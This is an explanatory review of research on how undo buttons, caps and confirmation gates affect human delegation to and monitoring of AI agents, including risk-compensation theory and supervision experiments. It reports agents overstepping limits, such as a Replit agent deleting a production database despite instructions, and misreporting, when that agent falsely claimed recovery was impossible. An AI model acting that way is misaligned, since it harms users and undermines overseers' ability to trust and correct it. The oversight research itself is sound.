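# Laboratory experiments on how safety nets change delegation to automated agents

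## What do experiments on safety nets and delegation measure?

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as moving files, sending messages, buying things or running commands. Most current agents run on large language models. Because agents make mistakes, the software around them often includes a safety net, a feature that prevents, limits or reverses the harm from an error. Researchers study whether people who know about a safety net delegate riskier work and check it less. They have long studied this question in road safety and insurance, but have barely begun to test it in experiments with AI agents.

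An office worker might ask an agent to sort the two thousand files in her team's shared folder, rename them to one pattern and delete the duplicates. At first she cannot reverse the agent's actions. She lets it rename the meeting notes, handles the contracts and all deletions herself, and reads the log of its actions as it works. A month later the software gains an undo button that restores the folder to its earlier state. She now hands over everything, including deletions, and answers her email while the agent works. It deletes a signed contract that differs by one clause from an older draft, and she does not notice.

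A safety net can change three outcomes that an experiment has to measure separately: delegation, vigilance and error detection. Delegation is handing a task to an agent. Researchers measure it by which tasks people hand over, how many, and with what permissions, such as whether the agent may delete files or only move them. Vigilance is the attention and effort a person spends watching for the agent's errors. Researchers measure it by the minutes she spends on the log or the number of files she opens to check. To measure how many errors she catches, experimenters plant mistakes, known as seeded errors, and calculate the share that participants find, known as the detection rate.

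These outcomes can change independently. The worker could delegate more and monitor the agent just as closely. She could also spend half as much time reading the log and catch as many errors as before, if the other half had never revealed any. Once she delegates deletions, her detection rate can fall even if she is just as attentive, because a missing file leaves nothing to look at and is harder to notice. A fair comparison therefore needs the same seeded errors with and without undo. Reduced vigilance isn't always a mistake, since monitoring has little benefit if undo restores everything without effort or loss.

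### Safety nets before, during and after the action

A confirmation gate makes the agent wait for a person's approval before it acts, for example before deleting 212 files. A cap sets a fixed limit on what the agent can spend, change or lose while it works, such as fifty deletions per run. Undo restores all or part of the earlier state afterwards. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies agent failures that users reported on Reddit, also divides its advice on oversight into before, during and after execution. It warns that making an agent's behavior visible is not enough by itself for effective oversight.

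The safety nets require different amounts of attention from the person. A gate protects only someone who reads the prompt, so it depends on vigilance that it may erode. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes this danger as alarm fatigue, in which people grow numb to constant and often false alarms, and proposes that systems interrupt the user only when a task is critical or uncertain. A cap works even when nobody is looking, but it limits the number of deletions and not their importance, so the contract may be among the fifty files deleted. Undo works only if somebody notices the error in time, and it cannot reverse effects outside the folder, such as a colleague having sent a wrong draft to a client.

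People respond to the safety net they believe they have, which may differ from the real one. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database, the live data of a working service, despite repeated instructions restricting changes. It then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible (*When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, 2026). Overestimating what can be recovered probably leads to worse behavior than underestimating it, because a user who wrongly believes that an undo button covers deletions has good reason to delegate them. Experimenters who provide an undo button therefore also need to ask participants what they think it restores.

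### Risk compensation

The theory behind these worries is called risk compensation, and it holds that people take more risk or less care because they are, or feel, protected. Its best-known statement comes from the economist Sam Peltzman, who in 1975 examined American accident data from 1947 to 1972 to see what the car safety rules of the 1960s had achieved. Those rules required features such as seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. In Peltzman's model, drivers accept a higher chance of death in exchange for more "driving intensity" (speed, thrills, recklessness). A safety device reduces the added risk of death that comes with intensity, so drivers choose more of it.

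The model does not specify how much more, as Vrolix (2006) stresses in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*. Suppose a device would cut a driver's risk from 100 to 75 if he drove as before, but he speeds up until it reaches 85. He is still safer than he was, but he has lost two-fifths of the gain. Peltzman went further than his model required, concluding from his data that regulation had not changed the highway death rate at all and that part of the burden had shifted from drivers to pedestrians.

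The psychologist Gerald Wilde predicted something close to complete compensation. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, Wilde (1982) argued that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk a population is willing to accept, which he called the target level of risk. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares the mechanism to a thermostat. Road users compare the risk they perceive with their target and adjust their behavior until the two agree, so a safer road or car changes the accident rate only until people have adapted. Only a change in the target has a lasting effect. A favorite example is Sweden's switch from left-hand to right-hand traffic in 1967. Accidents fell sharply while drivers felt unsafe, but by Vrolix's account they returned to their earlier level over about a year.

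For the shared folder, Peltzman's model predicts that the worker gives up some of the protection from undo by delegating bigger jobs and taking more free time. Wilde's predicts that she keeps delegating and relaxing until she expects to lose as much as before, so the undo button makes her faster but no safer.

Wilde's version has drawn heavy criticism. O'Neill and Williams, in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, asked how individual drivers could sense a national accident rate and return it to a constant level, and pointed out that American road deaths per head fell by 26% between 1966 and 1987. *Risk Compensation* (Masliah, 2018) summarizes a logical objection from Rune Elvik, a road safety researcher. Defenders of the theory can treat a steady accident rate as confirmation and explain a fall by saying that the target level of risk must have changed, so no result could count against the theory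 unless someone measures the target independently.

O'Neill and Williams did not deny that people ever adjust. They thought it plausible for better brakes or headlights, which drivers notice and get immediate feedback from, and implausible for airbags. James Hedlund, in his lecture *Risky business* (2000), took a similar middle course. He described compensation as the idea that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions, and set out four conditions, each of which has to hold before compensation becomes likely:

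- The person knows of the measure. An undo button on the screen qualifies; a silent nightly backup does not.
- The measure affects the person, by changing how the task goes or how safe it feels.
- The person has a motive to change. The office worker has one, since each hour off the log is an hour for other work.
- The person is free to change. If her employer forbids agents to delete files, undo cannot tempt her to delegate deletions.

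By these rules, undo for AI agents looks like a strong candidate for compensation. But Elvik, whose conditions Vrolix also reviews, expected more adaptation to measures that make an accident less probable, such as antilock brakes, than to measures that make it less severe, such as airbags. A confirmation gate makes an error less probable, while a cap or an undo button limits the damage after an error. By that reasoning, gates should reduce people's care more than undo does. However, the usual explanation for the difference is that brakes give the driver feedback and airbags do not, and an undo button gives plenty of feedback to anyone who has used it. Only an experiment that compares the safety nets side by side could show which prediction is right.

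Researchers still disagree about how common and how large compensation is, even for cars. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation in American time series, but the engineering benefits of the devices appeared to be much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model on richer data and found little or no compensation. Vrolix reports that Garbacz did find support for it in the early 1990s, in seat belt data from New Zealand and the United States. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* reports that most tests of car safety policy found some compensation, but notes that they relied on aggregate data, which cannot show whether the people who gained protection were the people who changed their driving.

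Studies that observe individuals more closely also find effects. Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, reported overcompensation on specific driver behaviors in a simulation. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless* describes a Dutch study on real roads in which people who did not usually wear seat belts drove faster and braked later after buckling up at the experimenter's request. The article still holds that such behavior does not cancel the benefit of protection. Peltzman accepted some of the later criticism of his data, and Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* gives the interpretation that has held up best, which is that seat belts saved lives and riskier driving offset a portion of the gain. It is reasonable to expect people with an undo button to compensate partially, but a claim of full compensation would need much better evidence than Wilde's supporters have produced.

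### How the experiments work

Accident statistics compare years or states that differ in many ways besides their seat belt laws. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning which participants have the safety net. Any other differences between the groups are then due to chance, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large those differences are likely to be.

In a between-subjects design, each participant sees one condition and the experimenter compares groups. In a within-subjects design, each participant goes through all the conditions and the experimenter compares that person's behavior across them, which takes fewer people but lets them notice what is changing. The office worker's story is a poor within-subjects comparison because by the time she got the undo button, she also had a month's experience with the agent. Experimenters deal with this problem by varying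 the order of conditions between participants.

*People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023) used both designs. Testers on the streets of Paris, sometimes wearing a mask, asked pedestrians for directions in more than 4,500 encounters. Pedestrians came between 1 and 4 centimeters closer when the tester was masked. In the laboratory, 64 people approached virtual characters and chose distances 12 to 18% shorter when the character wore a mask. Participants who estimated the same risk with and without the mask showed no credible change in distance, which is good evidence that belief in the protection drives the effect. Even under assumptions chosen to favor compensation, the shorter distance never fully offset the mask's protection.

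To compare results across tasks with different scales, researchers report an effect size, often Cohen's d. It is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a group:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD

In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) randomly gave people a helmet or a cap before a computer game of risk. The helmet group took more risks, with an effect size of d = 0.59. By a rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues (2019) did not replicate the result in *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control*.

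A participant who flags every action catches every error, so researchers pair the detection rate with the false-alarm rate, the share of correct actions that a participant flags. Suppose an agent moves 40 files and 5 of the moves are seeded errors. Someone who flags 4 of the 5 errors and 7 of the 35 correct moves has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. If having an undo option lowers both rates, she has become less inclined to flag moves in general, whereas if it lowers only her detection rate, she has become worse at telling errors from correct moves.

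Research on cockpits and control rooms distinguishes two failures of supervision. Automation complacency means watching a system too little because it has seemed reliable. Automation bias means giving a system's output more weight than one's own evidence, and so following a wrong suggestion or overlooking a problem that the system did not flag. *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026) suggests that both could arise with agents that manage people's privacy. Participants describing the agents they wanted hoped for "peace of mind" from proactive monitoring, and several implied that the agent should have access broad enough to manage everything. These were wishes about a future product, and the study did not observe how participants would supervise it. Both failures can also occur without a safety net, so an experiment on undo needs a comparison group that uses the same agent with no undo.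 Otherwise, the experiment cannot separate complacency caused by undo from complacency caused by the agent's good record.

### How much of the evidence concerns AI agents

Few experiments directly test how safety nets change delegation to automated agents. None seems to have randomly given some users of an AI agent an undo button or a spending cap and then measured both what they delegated and how closely they watched the agent.

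*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) is the nearest study, in which 20 computer science students completed five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands and send messages. The students rated their trust in the agent and their wish for it to ask before acting, both from 1 to 5. For sending an email to a professor, the wish to be asked reached 4.65 and trust dropped to 3.10. The ratings showed no such pattern for checking a final assignment before submission, although that task carried higher stakes and the study also classed it as irreversible. The researchers suspect that irreversibility matters most when other people see the result. But an email differs from a timetable or a file search in many ways besides reversibility, and the students rated their preferences afterwards rather than choosing what to delegate.

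Actual choices look different in *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026). The study assigned 73 undergraduates in rotation to use a website with an AI assistant, without one, or with an assistant they were told to use as much as possible. The sixteen tasks included reading, creating, updating and deleting records. Students did not systematically avoid delegating riskier operations such as deletion, and differences between students accounted for about half the variation in how much they used the assistant. The website existed only for the study, so a wrong deletion would have done them little harm, which may be why the permanence of deletion did not deter them.

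Most of what researchers know therefore comes by analogy from experiments on reversible choices, insurance, protective equipment, driver assistance and older kinds of automation. Many of those experiments randomly assign the protection, but they lack an agent that acts on the person's behalf. A cyclist in a helmet still steers the bicycle, while a person who has delegated a task may be absent when it goes wrong.

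## When does it make sense to check less because a safety net exists?

The office worker who stopped reading the agent's log may have been careless or may have made good use of her undo button, depending on how much checking was worth her time. We can estimate this with a small model that adds the value of the time spent checking to the expected loss from missed errors, then finds the number of minutes of checking that makes the total lowest.

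### How much checking is worth its cost

Suppose the agent makes a serious error in a job with probability p, and an error that nobody corrects costs L. Undo restores a fraction r of that loss, called the recoverable share. Checking costs c per minute, and a person who checks for e minutes catches an error with probability 1 − exp(−ke), where k measures how quickly she finds errors. An error she catches costs nothing more. Her expected cost for the job is:

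ce + p(1 − r)L exp(−ke)

The first term is the cost of her time. The second is the residual loss, the expected loss that remains after she has checked and undo has restored what it can. A little more checking reduces the residual loss at a rate of k times its current size, so she should stop when k times the residual loss equals c. Solving for e gives the best checking time:

e* = (1/k) ln[k p (1 − r) L / c]

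If the bracket is 1 or less, even the first moments of checking leave her worse off, so she should not check at all.

Suppose p = 0.05, L = $1,000, c = $1 and k = 0.5, which means each minute of checking finds about 39% of the remaining errors. Without undo, the bracket is 25, so she checks for 6.4 minutes and catches 96% of errors. That cuts her expected loss from $50 to $2. With an undo button that restores 80% of any loss, the bracket drops to 5, so she checks for 3.2 minutes and catches only 80% of errors. Each missed error now costs her $200 instead of $1,000, so her expected loss is still $2, and the whole benefit of undo is the 3.2 minutes of checking she saves.

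This resembles Wilde's thermostat, but the worker has no target level of risk. She stops checking at $2 because another minute would cost more than it saves. Once undo restores more than 96% of a loss, she doesn't check at all, and further improvements in undo reduce her remaining loss, which is 50 cents at 99%.

The recoverable share, r, has to account for errors that nobody notices in time. If an undo button restores the whole folder but she discovers only four out of five missed errors while she can still reverse them, r is 0.8. If spending less time on the log also makes her slower to discover errors later, r falls as she checks less, and the formula underestimates how much she should check.

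### What happens when the user is wrong about undo

Now suppose the worker believes that undo restores 80% of a loss, but it actually restores only 40%. She still checks for 3.2 minutes, but her residual loss is $6. The table compares her with users who have other beliefs.

| Believed r | Actual r | Minutes of checking | Errors caught | Residual loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no undo) | 0 | 6.4 | 96% | $2.00 | $8.44 |
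| 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 80% | $2.00 | $5.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 80% | $6.00 | $9.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 5.4 | 93% | $2.00 | $7.42 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 93% | $0.67 | $6.08 |

The user who overestimates undo pays $9.22 in total, more than she would pay with no undo button. If she believes r is 0.8, she is worse off than without the button whenever the true value is below about 0.48. Underestimating undo costs less. A user who believes r is 0.4 when it is really 0.8 wastes time on checking, which costs her 86 cents more than if she knew the true value. The opposite mistake costs $1.80.

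Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives a general formula for this cost from a similar model in which the user misjudges the agent's error rate. If the true danger is m times what the user believes, and she still does some checking, the mistake costs her (c/k)(m − 1 − ln m). In the example, she expects to lose 20% of the damage and actually loses 60%, so m is 3 and the formula gives $1.80. Underestimating the danger costs more than overestimating it by the same factor, and the gap widens as the factor grows. At a factor of ten, underestimating costs almost five times as much.

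Users of AI agents can easily misjudge r. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the user must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. They tested recovery on files, databases and Git, a system that tracks versions of code. Restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the old text but erased whatever a colleague had written since. In Git, the documented way to reverse a commit (a saved set of changes) did not fully restore the earlier state when a merge was pending.

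Waghmare and Sufi also sorted 536 tools that agents can call into five classes of reversibility. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools with AI help and rated 148. He agreed with the original label on 75, placed 67 in a less reversible class and placed 6 in a more reversible one. The review was neither blind nor independent, so it does not show which labels were right. But a specialist with written definitions disagreed with about half the labels, so an office worker glancing at an undo button is unlikely to judge reversibility much better.

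The economist W. Kip Viscusi called the way protection can weaken people's precautions the "lulling effect". In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, he found no downward shift in poisoning rates for products with safety caps, partly, he thought, because parents left the caps off the bottles. Poisonings from related products without caps increased. He thought people misjudged how much the rules reduced risk, but acknowledged he could not separate the effect of the caps from other changes in behavior during the 1970s. If undo has a similar spillover, people who get used to it in one program may also check less in another that lacks it.

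### What an experiment has to measure

The second and third rows of the table show why less checking does not prove that a user has made a mistake. Both users check for 3.2 minutes and catch 80% of errors, but one is right about what undo restores and the other has tripled her residual loss. An experimenter who recorded only checking time and the detection rate could not tell them apart. The experimenter also has to ask participants what they think undo restores and calculate what each of them actually loses after undo has worked.

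Viscusi and Cavallo (1994) studied both beliefs and precautions in a field test of cigarette lighters with a child-resistant feature. The 200 participants thought the new lighters were safer, but the researchers found no clear evidence that they overestimated the improvement. The researchers estimated that the feature would prevent far more fire injuries than any relaxation of care would cause. The participants' reduced care could therefore have been a reasonable response to a safer product.

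Automation researchers face the same problem when they call low monitoring "complacency." *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how often people in a flight simulation should look at an automated task while doing others. When applied to earlier data, the calculation showed that participants with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than the ideal. But they became more efficient over time, which does not fit the idea that they had grown complacent. In the paper's model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is, whereas in the checking model, people should check a more reliable agent less. Experimenters therefore have to work out the right amount of checking for each task.

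### How the result depends on the way errors are found

The residual loss stays at exactly $2 only because the exponential curve assumes that every minute of checking finds the same fraction of the remaining errors. In practice, people often find the obvious errors first and then slow down. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a curve that slows down in this way in its worked examples, in which the detection probability has the form 1 − 1/(1 + ke). With this curve and the same numbers as before, the worker checks for 8 minutes without undo and about 2.5 minutes when undo restores 80%. Her residual loss falls from $10 to about $4.50, so she takes part of the benefit of undo as lower losses and part as saved time, much as Peltzman's model predicts for drivers.

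A short list of things to check can produce the opposite result. Suppose the agent moved 20 files, at most one move is wrong, and the worker can check one file with certainty in a minute. Without undo, each minute of checking saves $2.50 in expected losses and costs $1, so she checks every file and loses nothing to errors. If undo restores 80% of the loss, each minute saves only 50 cents, so she checks none. Her expected loss from errors rises from zero to $10, but she is better off because she avoids $20 worth of checking. An observer could easily mistake this for reckless overcompensation.

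Lijo proves that a user who believes the error rate is lower never has reason to check more, no matter how the chance of catching an error depends on time spent checking. The same holds for a user who believes undo restores more, because the error rate and the unrecovered share affect expected loss only through their product. How much less the user should check does depend on how detection varies with checking time, so experimenters need to measure detection at several checking times before they can judge whether participants reduced their checking too much.

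### Delegating more, and losses that fall on others

Undo also makes more jobs worth delegating. In the original example, checking and residual loss together cost $8.44 per job without undo and $5.22 with it. A job that would take the worker seven minutes to do herself, or $7 of her time, is therefore worth delegating only if she has undo. Each extra job adds $2 of residual loss, so her total losses can rise even though every decision to delegate is sensible.

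A safety net may also lead a user to delegate riskier jobs. If undo recovers 80% of the loss, a job where an error costs $5,000 warrants the same 6.4 minutes of checking as a job where an error costs $1,000 and can't be undone. Participants who can choose their tasks may therefore not check any less, because they have switched to riskier ones. To separate reduced checking from riskier delegation, the experimenter has to let some participants choose what to delegate and give others a fixed set of tasks.

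In the basic version of Huang and colleagues' model, a worker either does a task herself, delegates it without checking, or delegates it and checks. The benefit of delegating rises linearly with the share of work she hands over, so she hands over all of it or none, and a small change in her abilities can switch her from one option to another. The model has no undo button, but reducing the worker's loss from failure can represent one. With the default numbers, a worker whose checking is too poor to be worthwhile delegates when the burden of doing the task herself exceeds 1.4 units. An undo that removed 80% of her loss would lower that threshold to 0.92, so she would delegate some tasks she used to do herself, and she would check none of them.

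Checking less can be bad overall when someone else pays for the errors. Suppose there is no undo, but the worker's employer covers 80% of any loss. She faces the same costs as if undo restored 80%, so she again checks for 3.2 minutes. But the employer's payment doesn't recover any of the loss, so the expected loss is now $10, of which she pays $2 and her employer $8. Her choice is rational for her, but the two of them together would do best with 6.4 minutes of checking. Economists call this problem moral hazard when insurance causes it.

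Huang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about institutions. A worker who checks poorly can rationally delegate so much that her employer is worse off than before it had AI, even if she knows exactly how accurate the AI is. Overestimating its accuracy makes this more common. They illustrate the model with data from a clinician who diagnosed 38 cases alone and with AI. The clinician got 17 completely right alone and 15 with AI, but spent about a third less time per case when using AI. The AI alone got 14 right. The example is meant to show how to fit the model to data, not to test it, and a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

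### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of these ideas in an experiment on AI models rather than people. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short financial briefs containing nine figures from company filings. Each brief had either no error or one seeded error, such as a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer could look up the correct figures one at a time. Lijo told it to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each error that reached the client as 10 hours lost. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes, which was better than checking nothing if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

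The experiment varied the error rate instead of including an undo button. In the model, both affect the best checking time in the same way, so cutting the error rate to a fifth reduces checking by as much as an undo that restores 80%. In 120 reviews, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate. As the model predicts, the average number of lookups rose with the logarithm of that rate, by about five for every tenfold increase.

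In 96% of individual reviews, the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, reviewers checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews. They checked every line in just over half of reviews at 5%, and in all of them from 10% upward. This all-or-nothing approach was not quite the best strategy, because a single lookup caught about a third of the seeded errors. Lijo estimates that at 5%, making one lookup would have saved about four minutes per draft compared with making none or all nine.

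The same could happen in an experiment on undo. Suppose average checking time falls from 6.4 to 3.2 minutes. In the worked example, if everyone halves their checking, they still catch 80% of errors. If half the participants stop checking and the rest carry on, the group catches only 48%. Researchers who report only the average would miss this difference.

Lijo also tested what happens when the reviewer is given a false error rate. With 40 drafts and a true error rate of 30%, the reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups on average when told that the rate was 3%. Wrong figures remained in 22.5% of the finished briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. By the time values in its instructions, checking less saved 21 minutes per draft and caused 135 minutes of later damage. The reviewer corrected every error that its lookups exposed, so the harm came entirely from checking less. Telling it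 to treat the stated error rate as unverified did not help much. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

These results come from one AI model following explicit prices, in a study too small to detect any but large effects. Lijo fixed the hypotheses before the main run but did not register them with an outside body. The tests in which the stated error rates were true included no faulty drafts at 2% and only one at 5%, so they provide almost no evidence about missed errors when errors are rare. Unlike the model, people usually have to judge an agent's reliability from experience, rarely know how much harm a missed error will do, and get bored. It is still unclear whether they would check everything, nothing or something in between.

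## How well do people catch the mistakes of AI agents they supervise?

In recent experiments, people supervising AI agents caught between one in seven and three in four of the errors researchers showed them. They did worse when errors were rare, when the screen hid important information, and when they did not know what to look for. None of these experiments varied whether people had an undo option or a cap. A few varied the confirmation gate, and the rest measured how vigilant people were when everyone had the same safety net.

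### A dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask its user to approve commands before it runs them, so each prompt is a confirmation gate. It also has an "auto mode", in which a separate automated classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large experiment that compared the classifier with people.

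In one coding study, 1,053 paid professional testers from a research vendor worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. It allowed 6 that the testers had blocked.

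| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and the classifier, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. That figure assumes that the testers would have checked as they did without the classifier. Anthropic did not test the combination, and people may check less when they share the job. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, where a second check would have been most useful.

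Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like alarm fatigue, but testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Anthropic does not report randomizing session length or the position of the dangerous prompt. Randomizing when each person sees the dangerous command could separate the two explanations.

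The testers had little reason to protect code that was not theirs. In the checking model, someone who bears none of the loss should not check at all, so developers working on their own projects might catch more. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it built the classifier, sells the product, and published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default for many customers. It gives no false-alarm rate for either side of the experiment, which makes it hard to judge how much better the classifier is. The classifier clearly does not block most commands in practice, since one customer, Gusto, saw a denial in only about 10% of its sessions, but one that blocked 89% of all commands, safe or not, would have got the same score.

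### Why approval rates do not measure vigilance

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Anthropic suggests that many users click through the prompts reflexively. The experiment makes that plausible, but the approval rate alone can't show it. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts, which is more than real users do. Someone who rejected 3% of prompts at random would approve 97% and catch almost none of the dangerous commands. The comparison with plans doesn't settle the question either, because people can reject a safe plan when they want the job done another way.

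Users often choose to avoid permission prompts. About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and identifies user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, users had approved everything in advance, a setting known as "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. People rarely report damage that a prompt prevented, so these reports show how permission checks fail but can't be used to estimate how often.

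*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) provides better evidence of change over time. It tracked 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes submitted by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and their comments on individual lines fell by 22%. A general drift toward leniency is an unlikely explanation, because approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period. Easier work is also unlikely, because the typical agent submission stayed the same size. But the reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was usually good. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise tended to become less involved as their confidence in an agent grew. Without seeded errors, researchers cannot tell how much of the change comes from justified trust and how much from reduced attention.

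### What happens when researchers change the gate

A permission prompt normally shows only the agent's next step, which may look harmless. Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report, then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so the user can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

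*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of the prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per version. Each volunteer judged twelve requests, six of them unsafe. The fullest version contained the same facts as a chronological log, but it linked the relevant steps and displayed the action's combined effect above the buttons.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
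|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Volunteers caught 45% of unsafe requests with the simplest prompt and 76% with the fullest, while the share of safe requests they refused rose only from 8% to 14%. The fullest prompt therefore helped them tell unsafe requests from safe ones, and did not just make them refuse more. Most of the improvement came from the added information. The benefit of reorganizing that information was uncertain. It reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 points after adjustment, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The analysis was exploratory, and every volunteer had a gate of some kind.

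Even with the simplest prompt, the volunteers' detection rate was more than three times that of the coding testers. The tasks differed in many ways, but one likely reason is that half of the requests the volunteers reviewed were unsafe, and reviewing them was their only task. The coding testers saw a single dangerous command in the middle of other work, which is closer to how people encounter an agent's serious mistakes. A prompt that works well when bad requests are frequent may work much less well when the first one arrives after a week of good ones.

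In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants decided whether to approve each action themselves, and others had a model review the actions. The rest set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

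People who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved each action and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them while the agent worked, and they tended to say yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, 133 had a person's approval. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the minutes spent writing them.

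This could be risk compensation, if people who had written a rule felt protected and read the prompts less carefully. It could also be selection, if cautious people wrote "never" for deletions and left more permissive people to answer prompts about them. But selection can't explain the whole result, because the rule-writing group let through about 60% of all the unrequested actions, compared with about 40% for people who reviewed actions one at a time. The cause is still uncertain because Yan compared complete designs that differed in several ways and added people to the rule-writing group after the first randomized sample.

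### Checking work that looks finished

Many users look only at an agent's result and skip the individual steps. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each use a coding agent to do six short Python tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two of the tasks, and in two its code visibly failed the automated checks. In the other two, the code passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke one of the requirements.

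Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). When they missed it, they usually did not know anything was wrong, and in 34 of the 43 misses (79%) they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Self-rated advanced programmers fixed the defect in 57% of tasks, compared with 17% for self-rated beginners, but experience with AI agents did not help.

Participants who missed a defect had usually done some checking. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants went beyond the required automated checks, often by rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. One defect made a billing program ignore refunds, which a participant could expose by entering a charge with an equal refund and seeing whether the balance came to zero. Participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35 tasks, and in five of those they looked at the evidence and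 did not see the problem. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they recognized the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. Counting only clicks or test runs would have made many of the unsuccessful participants look vigilant.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. One correct result is weak evidence that an agent has become reliable, so a drop this steep would be hard to justify. But the 9% figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty, with fix rates from 8% to 75%. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, though Dissanayake and colleagues call it only suggestive.

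Feedback may have been more useful. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were better targeted. Practice could also explain some of the improvement.

The automated checks were a partial safety net. Code had to pass them before participants could hand in a task, and the researchers had explained that the checks covered only basic functionality. One participant still assumed the code was correct once it passed the checks and test cases. Every participant had the checks, so the experiment cannot show whether they made people less careful. Another participant put in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes, which would reduce checking with or without a safety net.

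People were similarly overconfident when they reviewed agents that search the web. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The first used Magentic-UI, an agent that lets people edit its plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it instead, and only three participants noticed.

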